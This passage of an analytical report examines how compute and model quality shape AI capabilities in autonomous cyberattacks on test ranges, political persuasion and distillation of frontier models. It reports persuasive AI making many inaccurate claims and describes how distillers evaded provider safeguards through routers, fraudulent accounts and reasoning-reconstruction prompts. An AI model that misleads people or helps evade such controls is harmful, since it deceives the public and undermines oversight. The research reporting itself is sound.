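AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing complete attacks. An attack on one range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this range and one other. Increasing the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A 59 percent gain corresponds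 to an exponent $a$ of about 0.2 in the formula $Y=kC^a$.

Better models made a much bigger difference than more tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. If the number of steps grows with tokens at an exponent of 0.2, GPT-4o would need about 6,000 times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6. This is probably an underestimate, because older models tended to stop making progress early.

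A small token budget can also hide what a good model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

The returns look higher when AISI measures the length of task a model can complete instead of its success rate, another example of the difference between bounded and unbounded measures. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that frontier models could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens allowed tasks seven times as long, an exponent of 0.65. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so an actor with both the best model and a large budget has an advantage that neither would provide alone.

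But the sums are still small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, neither of which finished the range. Mythos Preview's list price was five times as high, so Blake Crosley estimates that a run costs a few hundred dollars. An earlier estimate of $12,500 applied the rate for text the model writes to every token, although many of the tokens an agent uses are text it reads, which costs less.

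### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks that test individual skills. On the cyber ranges, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled.

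A lag of several months can amount to a modest difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If task length grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.65, the weaker model could make up the difference with about 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus, so using the weaker model would cost only about 1.3 to 2.7 times as much. This assumes that extra tokens help the weaker model as much as the stronger one, but GLM-5.2's stall suggests that they sometimes don't.

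AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models began to do so in July, when Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version later succeeded in six. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a very reliable model, since a 10 percent success rate gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts if the attempts are independent and the defender doesn't respond.

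By then AISI was building harder tests. It designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra had needed $429 and 42.6 hours.

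This test was easier than attacking a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. The results therefore measure what the model can do without those safeguards, and are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with it.

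The test still separates the effect of model quality from that of inference spending. One generation of models failed every time, and the next succeeded every time at a price most individuals could pay. A rich attacker with the older model would have done worse than a poor attacker with a version of the newer model without safeguards. Control over the capability therefore depends mainly on who has a model without safeguards. If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to this harder test, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

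### One target or thousands

Blake Crosley discusses Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest, in which defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers do. If returns are logarithmic, outspending an opponent on a single target achieves fairly little, even though such a contest would seem to favour whoever has the most compute. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, an attacker who spends ten times as much as the defender gains about 18 points. A defender who had spent $100 could cancel that advantage by spending another $900. Banks, criminal gangs and small governments can all afford such amounts, so a large budget may give neither side a lasting advantage.

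Other differences between attackers and defenders matter more than the price of tokens. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a defender who finds a flaw can fix it for every user, and companies that rely on the same open-source program can share the cost of searching it for flaws. Users who are slow to install updates remain vulnerable until they do. Crosley reports that a researcher used a small open-weight model to turn a public fix for the Chrome browser into a working exploit in eight hours, for about $20.

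Large budgets have a much greater advantage when attackers don't care which target they compromise. The table gives an illustrative comparison of two ways to spend the same money, using the numbers in AISI's example and assuming that each attempt costs $10 and all targets are equally hard.

| Budget | Chance of success, all spent on one target | Average number of successes, $10 on each target |
|---|---|---|
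| $10 | 30% | 0.3 |
| $100 | 48% | 3 |
| $1,000 | 66% | 30 |
| $10,000 | 84% | 300 |

Spending a thousand times as much on attacking one system less than triples the chance of breaking into it, but spreading that money across a thousand times as many systems produces a thousand times as many successful attacks. Returns to spending are therefore higher for attacking many systems than for finding or exploiting a flaw in any one program. In practice, returns would diminish somewhat as attackers ran out of easy targets. Nobody has published measurements of these returns against many defended organisations, so this part of the case is based mostly on arithmetic.

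Defenders can also search many programs at once, but they then have to fix what they find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic was paying security professionals to check reports before it passed them on. AISI ran into a similar limit when it spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in its own computing platform. The tokens for the project cost less than £1,000, according to Crosley, but AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort the important reports from the rest. Large software companies have more such engineers, so they can benefit more from cheap detection than a volunteer who maintains a program alone.

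Attackers' main difficulty may be staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every test of vulnerability research and exploitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 85 percent. In tests of evasion, the newer model succeeded 52 percent of the time and the older one 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Stronger models may eventually overcome both problems.

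More attacks make detection more likely, and defenders who notice one can often fix the underlying flaw everywhere. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of exposing the flaw, an attacker would have a 37 percent chance of using it 100 times without losing it, and less than a 1 percent chance of using it 500 times. A large campaign would therefore need a steady supply of new flaws and exploits. A state or a large criminal group with an unrestricted frontier model could afford that supply, whereas someone with $168 might get into one poorly watched network.

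## Political persuasion

Forethought counts persuasion among the abilities that could help a small group seize power. If persuasiveness rose steeply with model size, the companies and states with the most compute could sway the public in ways nobody else could match. Experiments with tens of thousands of people suggest that it rises less steeply than that, and that a small model with the right training can rival a much larger one.

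### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words in favour of ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. A total of 25,982 American adults read a message from a model, a message by a person or, in the control group, nothing, and then said how far they agreed with one of the positions. The 22 open-weight models all received the same brief training in following instructions, so differences in that training couldn't distort the comparison.

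A message from a model of average size moved people 5.8 percentage points towards its position. The fitted difference between two models is

$$\Delta P = 1.26\,\ln\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are their numbers of parameters and ΔP is in percentage points. Ten times the parameters therefore adds 2.9 points.

That gain would be useful, but the formula probably overstates it for the largest models. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better than a power law did. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the power law allows gains of perhaps 5 points from future models. The difference could decide a close election, and the data don't firmly show which curve is right. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

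Much of the gain from size seems to have come from basic competence. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Models that averaged two or less out of three on this test persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for the score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The two commercial models already had full marks, so if competence explains the gain, larger models can't become more persuasive by improving on it. The study can't rule out that the gain came from some other quality that improves alongside competence.

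### Conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a larger study in which people could argue back. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each change to the AI added to its persuasiveness.

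| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

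The frontier models moved people's opinions by about 10.6 points. Ten times the compute would add about 1.6 points, making a conversation about 15 percent more persuasive. In the formula $Y=kC^a$, where $Y$ is persuasive effect and $C$ is compute, this corresponds to an exponent $a$ of about 0.06.

Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, could easily outweigh size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which used an estimated 6 and 12 times as much compute, respectively. It also beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

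To see whether post-training could replace size, the researchers paired Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's attitudes. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the most promising. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. Training the small model to imitate the most successful conversations produced no significant gain.

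Hackenburg's statement that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones (University of Oxford, 2025) is a little too strong. The small model matched an older version of GPT-4o, not the most persuasive model in the study. Each of its replies also depended on a large model, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. A small reward model might work just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

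The training data also cost money. At £12 an hour, roughly what participants earned in a later experiment, paying people for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A political party or public relations firm could afford this far more easily than a group of volunteers could.

Post-training doesn't always favour small actors either. The largest gain in the table came from changes that OpenAI made to GPT-4o and that the researchers couldn't observe. A company that can produce such gains and keeps the method secret could have an advantage that nobody would predict from its compute.

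### The loss of accuracy

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong than in less persuasive conversations. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

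Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30 percent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation under average conditions.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A model told to make things up became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. An honest persuader might therefore be able to check its claims without losing much influence, although checking takes extra work that a dishonest rival could skip.

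### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 found that newer models are more persuasive than many human alternatives. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that an older model was no more persuasive than campaign advertising.

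Chen and colleagues conclude that general improvements in AI made models more persuasive. But their experiment can't separate those improvements from changes in post-training, and it didn't compare models of known size. The ranking of developers was fairly stable, with Anthropic's Claude models at the top and xAI's Grok 4 at the bottom.

Using the same prompt as the *Science* study, they also failed to reproduce the overall benefit of asking for facts and evidence. The prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. A campaign can't assume that a prompt that worked on last year's model will work on the current one, and it has to run an experiment to find out what does.

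*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled people who had cash incentives to win. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7.

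The AI's main advantage over the debaters was how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Small models can also write quickly, so this advantage may not require a frontier model, though the study didn't include small models.

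### Why extra capability adds so little

Someone who already rates a policy at 80 out of 100 can move only 20 points higher, however good the argument. People also have reasons for their opinions and may resist changing them long before they reach the end of the scale. Persuasion measured this way is therefore bounded, so a better model can be only slightly more persuasive, and smaller actors can catch up.

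Opinions on familiar subjects seem especially hard to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes. It moved them 3.9 points towards Harris, much less than the best models achieved on policy issues in the *Science* study. The voters had presumably heard most of the arguments already.

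Additional claims also have diminishing returns. In the contest with debaters, the slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and moved people by roughly 10 points. At full speed, it made about 37 claims and moved them by 14. If the claims account for the whole effect, the first 12 moved people by about 0.8 points each and the next 25 by less than 0.2.

These limits may be specific to the format. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, so a ceiling on single messages didn't apply to conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction, but in a smaller study. A voice assistant that someone has relied on for years might be more persuasive than either.

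Attitudes are also an imperfect guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. Providing information changed attitudes but had no similar effect on behaviour. The curves for model size are based on attitudes, so they may not predict how well a larger model would get people to vote or protest.

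Most of the effect on attitudes also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign therefore has to reach people shortly before a vote or keep reaching them, and both require access to a large audience.

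### Who can reach people

A canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time, so a campaign used to need many canvassers to talk to many voters. With AI, a small charity can argue its case as well as a rich party can, but it still has to find people who will listen. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that finding an audience is the more important constraint. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

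The total effect of a campaign is roughly

$$\text{total change} = R \times q \times e$$

where R is the number of people it contacts, q is the share who take part in a conversation, and e is the average change in their attitudes. Suppose that a small group has the most persuasive AI in the *Science* study, which moves people 15.9 points, and can contact 100,000 people. A large platform uses an ordinary Llama model, which moves people 7.3 points, but can contact 10 million. If 1 percent of people take part in each case, the platform has 46 times as much total effect, despite using an AI that is less than half as persuasive.

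Even the platform would change the average attitude of the people it contacted by only 0.07 points, because 99 percent of them would ignore it. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion studies people who had no choice about seeing the message. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it changes them.

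Campaigns can reach voters without a platform. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them. This favors whoever has the best list of phone numbers, though voters can still delete the messages.

People come to a popular AI assistant with their own questions, so its owner doesn't have to persuade them to start talking. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 8 to 40 percent of respondents had used AI for election information, depending on the question. In another survey, 65 percent said they at least sometimes saw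 AI summaries in search results. If people stay with a default assistant as they do with a default search engine, controlling that default could matter much more than having a slightly more persuasive model.

The project also tested whether ChatGPT slanted its answers. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 users asked it the same political questions in their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by about 0.1 standard deviations. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, though McQue reports that chatbots sometimes make such recommendations.

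The audit shows that a company's choice about one feature can change the political information its users receive without their noticing. The answers favoured Democrats when a Democrat asked and Republicans when a Republican asked, so the slant isn't evidence that OpenAI was trying to help one side. The audit didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that AI suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the best models. Low returns to scale limit this kind of power, because a campaign that a developer refuses to help can use an open-weight model and lose little persuasiveness. Open-weight models do much less to protect people who use the developer's own assistant, since they would first have to notice a slant and then decide to switch.

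## Training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones

A developer that can't afford to train a frontier model can train a weaker one on the frontier model's answers. This technique, called distillation, threatens any lead that rests on training compute. The leader may spend billions of dollars learning to make a model reason well, and a follower may then copy much of that ability through ordinary customer accounts. How long an expensive capability stays with a few developers therefore depends partly on how much of it followers can copy.

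### How distillation works

Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. The developer first chooses prompts, usually concentrated on a skill it wants the student to learn, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning trace (the working that a model writes out before its final answer). It can then filter the answers by comparing them with known solutions to maths problems, running code against tests, or having another model grade essays. Finally, it trains the student, which has normally already been pretrained, to reproduce the text that passed.

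A small project can train a model on a few thousand answers from a larger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer pays for each answer once and can then train any number of models on it.

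A developer that runs the teacher itself can also see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose that a sentence begins "The cat slept on the". The teacher gives "mat" 60 percent, "sofa" 30 percent and "floor" 10 percent, while the student gives them 50, 25 and 25. In ordinary training, the student's loss on one token is

$$-\ln q(x)$$

where x is the token that came next in the text and q(x) is the student's probability for it. If the next word was "mat", the loss is 0.69, and training raises the probability of "mat" at the expense of everything else. To match the teacher's probabilities, the student instead minimises

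$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a)$$

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a. This loss is 0.97, and its lowest possible value is 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Training now raises "sofa" and lowers "floor" as well, although neither word appeared in the text.

An API normally returns only the words that the teacher picked. Averaged over many answers, training on those words leads to the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher picks "floor" a tenth of the time, but the training signal is much noisier. An outsider would need about a hundred samples at this point in the sentence to estimate that 10 percent to within about 3 points, whereas the teacher's owner can read it directly. Companies that distil their own models therefore get more information from each answer than outsiders can.

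### When a teacher helps

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how good a student becomes when it matches a teacher's probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The student's loss followed this formula to within about 1 percent:

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and teacher, $N$ is the student's parameter count, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters inside the brackets, and $γ$, are positive constants. The bracketed term shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data. The factor $g$ grows as the teacher gets stronger compared with what the student could have learned from text alone.

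A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises g. At first the student improves overall, but past a certain point the teacher's predictions are so hard to imitate that a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This effect is known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size predicts the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, and that the gap depends on both models' ability to learn as well as their size. A follower with a very small model may therefore gain little from access to the best teacher.

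Distillation beat ordinary training only when two conditions held. The student's compute or data had to be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because a model with enough text learns at least as well without a teacher. The teacher also had to exist already or have other uses. When a single student's compute total included all the compute used to train its teacher, ordinary training always gave the lower loss.

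Running the teacher also takes compute. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, so running a teacher ten times the student's size to produce the probabilities takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on them.

Distillation helps followers catch up, and they meet the second condition because someone else has paid to train the teacher model. Large companies also meet it because they can distill one expensive model into a family of cheaper ones, which frontier developers do routinely, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Selling all of these models spreads the cost of training over more products.

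### From copied style to copied reasoning

Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining on web text with full access to the teacher. Early attempts to train models on a commercial model's answers alone were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters because their own answers were fluent, confident and well structured. But they did no better on factual questions than before this training, and sometimes did worse. Adding examples made them sound more like ChatGPT without making them more accurate.

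Results were much better two years later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with a base model of 671 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was right. An early version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate during this training. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each (about 5.3 million attempts in total), its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

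DeepSeek then used R1 to write 800,000 examples and trained six smaller models on them, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. The table gives percentage scores for five of them on AIME, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). It also includes a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

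| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
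| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32B student came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but this is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics, and GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering. On programming, the same student scored half as high as GPT-4o.

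A large model could learn to reason by trial and error, but small ones mostly had to learn from a larger model's outputs. Of the two 32B models, the distilled one scored 26 points higher on AIME and 17 points higher on programming than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement-learning runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had produced no meaningful gains.

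Creating the training examples was cheap. By DeepSeek's accounts, it took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at $2 an hour, while the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU-hours, or about $284,000. Neither figure includes the cost of training the base model or running failed experiments.

Several things had changed since 2023. Small models were now trained on reasoning traces, which show how to reach an answer, while most of ChatGPT's early answers gave only the result. Developers had moved towards mathematics and code, where they can discard wrong answers automatically, and the student models started from better base models. DeepSeek's experiment can't separate these causes, but the pattern of its scores suggests that a small model can learn a method more easily than a large number of facts.

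### The accusations of 2026

R1 also started a dispute about where DeepSeek's own abilities came from. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, the memo described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that used third-party routers to hide their origin when accessing OpenAI's models. Just Security adds that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

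Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Their prompts focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer Claude had already given. In others, it had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

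Buying that many answers costs little compared with training a frontier model. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost $640,000. Coding sessions can be far longer, but even ten times as much, $6.4 million, would be a twentieth of the estimated cost of the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said Moonshot had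 used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in July. If so, distillation has already helped spread a capability that some American developers restrict.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train "R1 and V3", but R1 came out in January 2025, so these models could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published for anyone to use. Anthropic's account is more specific, but it relies on its own records of addresses, payments and account details, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports tighter export controls.

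China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the charges groundless, said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to the official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

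Distillation in general is legal and common, as the ministry's spokesperson said. The American government objects mainly to how companies got the answers, which involved false accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

### How much of the progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, would settle the question, but nobody has published such an experiment.

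DeepSeek's results count against the stronger American claim, at least for R1. R1-Zero got most of its mathematical ability from reinforcement learning, which didn't use anyone else's reasoning traces. Its base model may still have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models, though it says it didn't intentionally add such text in the final phase of pretraining. The 150,000 exchanges with Claude are also few compared with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek's own model wrote for its student models, but that comparison doesn't show how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

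Distillation probably matters more to some later models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is one anonymous source, but if the account is right, other models' outputs mattered enough to Z.AI that reduced access to them helped delay the release.

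The same report suggests that compute remains at least as important. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. Reuters concludes that distillation could weaken American chip controls, because followers can use it to draw on abilities that others paid to develop. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. They can both be right, because distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but training a large student model still takes a great deal.

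### What the student doesn't get

A company that trains on a leading model's outputs benefits from the leader's experiments without running them. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to save on research compute, and this is one way to do it. But the outputs don't show how the leader trained the model, which experiments failed or what to try next. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. DeepSeek thinks further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company that wants to overtake the leader therefore still needs its own compute for experiments.

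Distillation eases a shortage of inference compute but doesn't remove it, since whoever has more chips can still run more copies of either the student or the teacher. A smaller student needs less compute to run, though the saving is sometimes less than its size suggests. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the 32B student needs nearly as many operations as its teacher and mainly saves memory. The 7B student needs about a fifth as many operations as the teacher.

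Distillation transfers none of the private records or connections that the original model relied on. A model distilled from the one in Maven would have no satellite feed, and a distilled search assistant wouldn't have Google's click logs. For capabilities that depend mainly on data or legal authority, distillation copies only the model, which was already the easiest part to replace.

A student model may keep only some of its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its protections against misuse. The 2023 imitation study found that students picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text, so a student may well copy refusals if its developer leaves them in the training data. But it can't copy a company's practice of monitoring how customers use the model and closing accounts, and nobody can apply those safeguards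 to a student whose parameters are public.

The follower also has to wait until the teacher model exists and someone sells access to it. MiniMax began collecting answers from the new Claude within a day, but it still had to filter them, train on them and test the result. A few months' delay matters little for a cheap coding assistant, but much more for hacking or automated research.

### Countermeasures and who pays for them

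Reasoning traces are among the most valuable material for a distiller, so developers can hide them and show customers only a summary. This makes it harder for customers to trace errors and takes away one way for researchers to study the model. Distillers can partly get around this by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning, as DeepSeek did, and Anthropic now tries to detect such requests. The reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be useful for training a student model.

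Limits on how much each account can use are hard to set low enough to stop distillation without also restricting legitimate users. Anthropic's figures imply an average of nearly 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. If Anthropic had allowed half as many exchanges per account, the three companies would have needed another 24,000 accounts, and every heavy user would have lost half their access. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

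Developers therefore look for signs of coordination across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts. They also check identities more strictly. Anthropic, for example, has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. Many of the people who must now prove their identity depend on cheap access and can least afford to go elsewhere.

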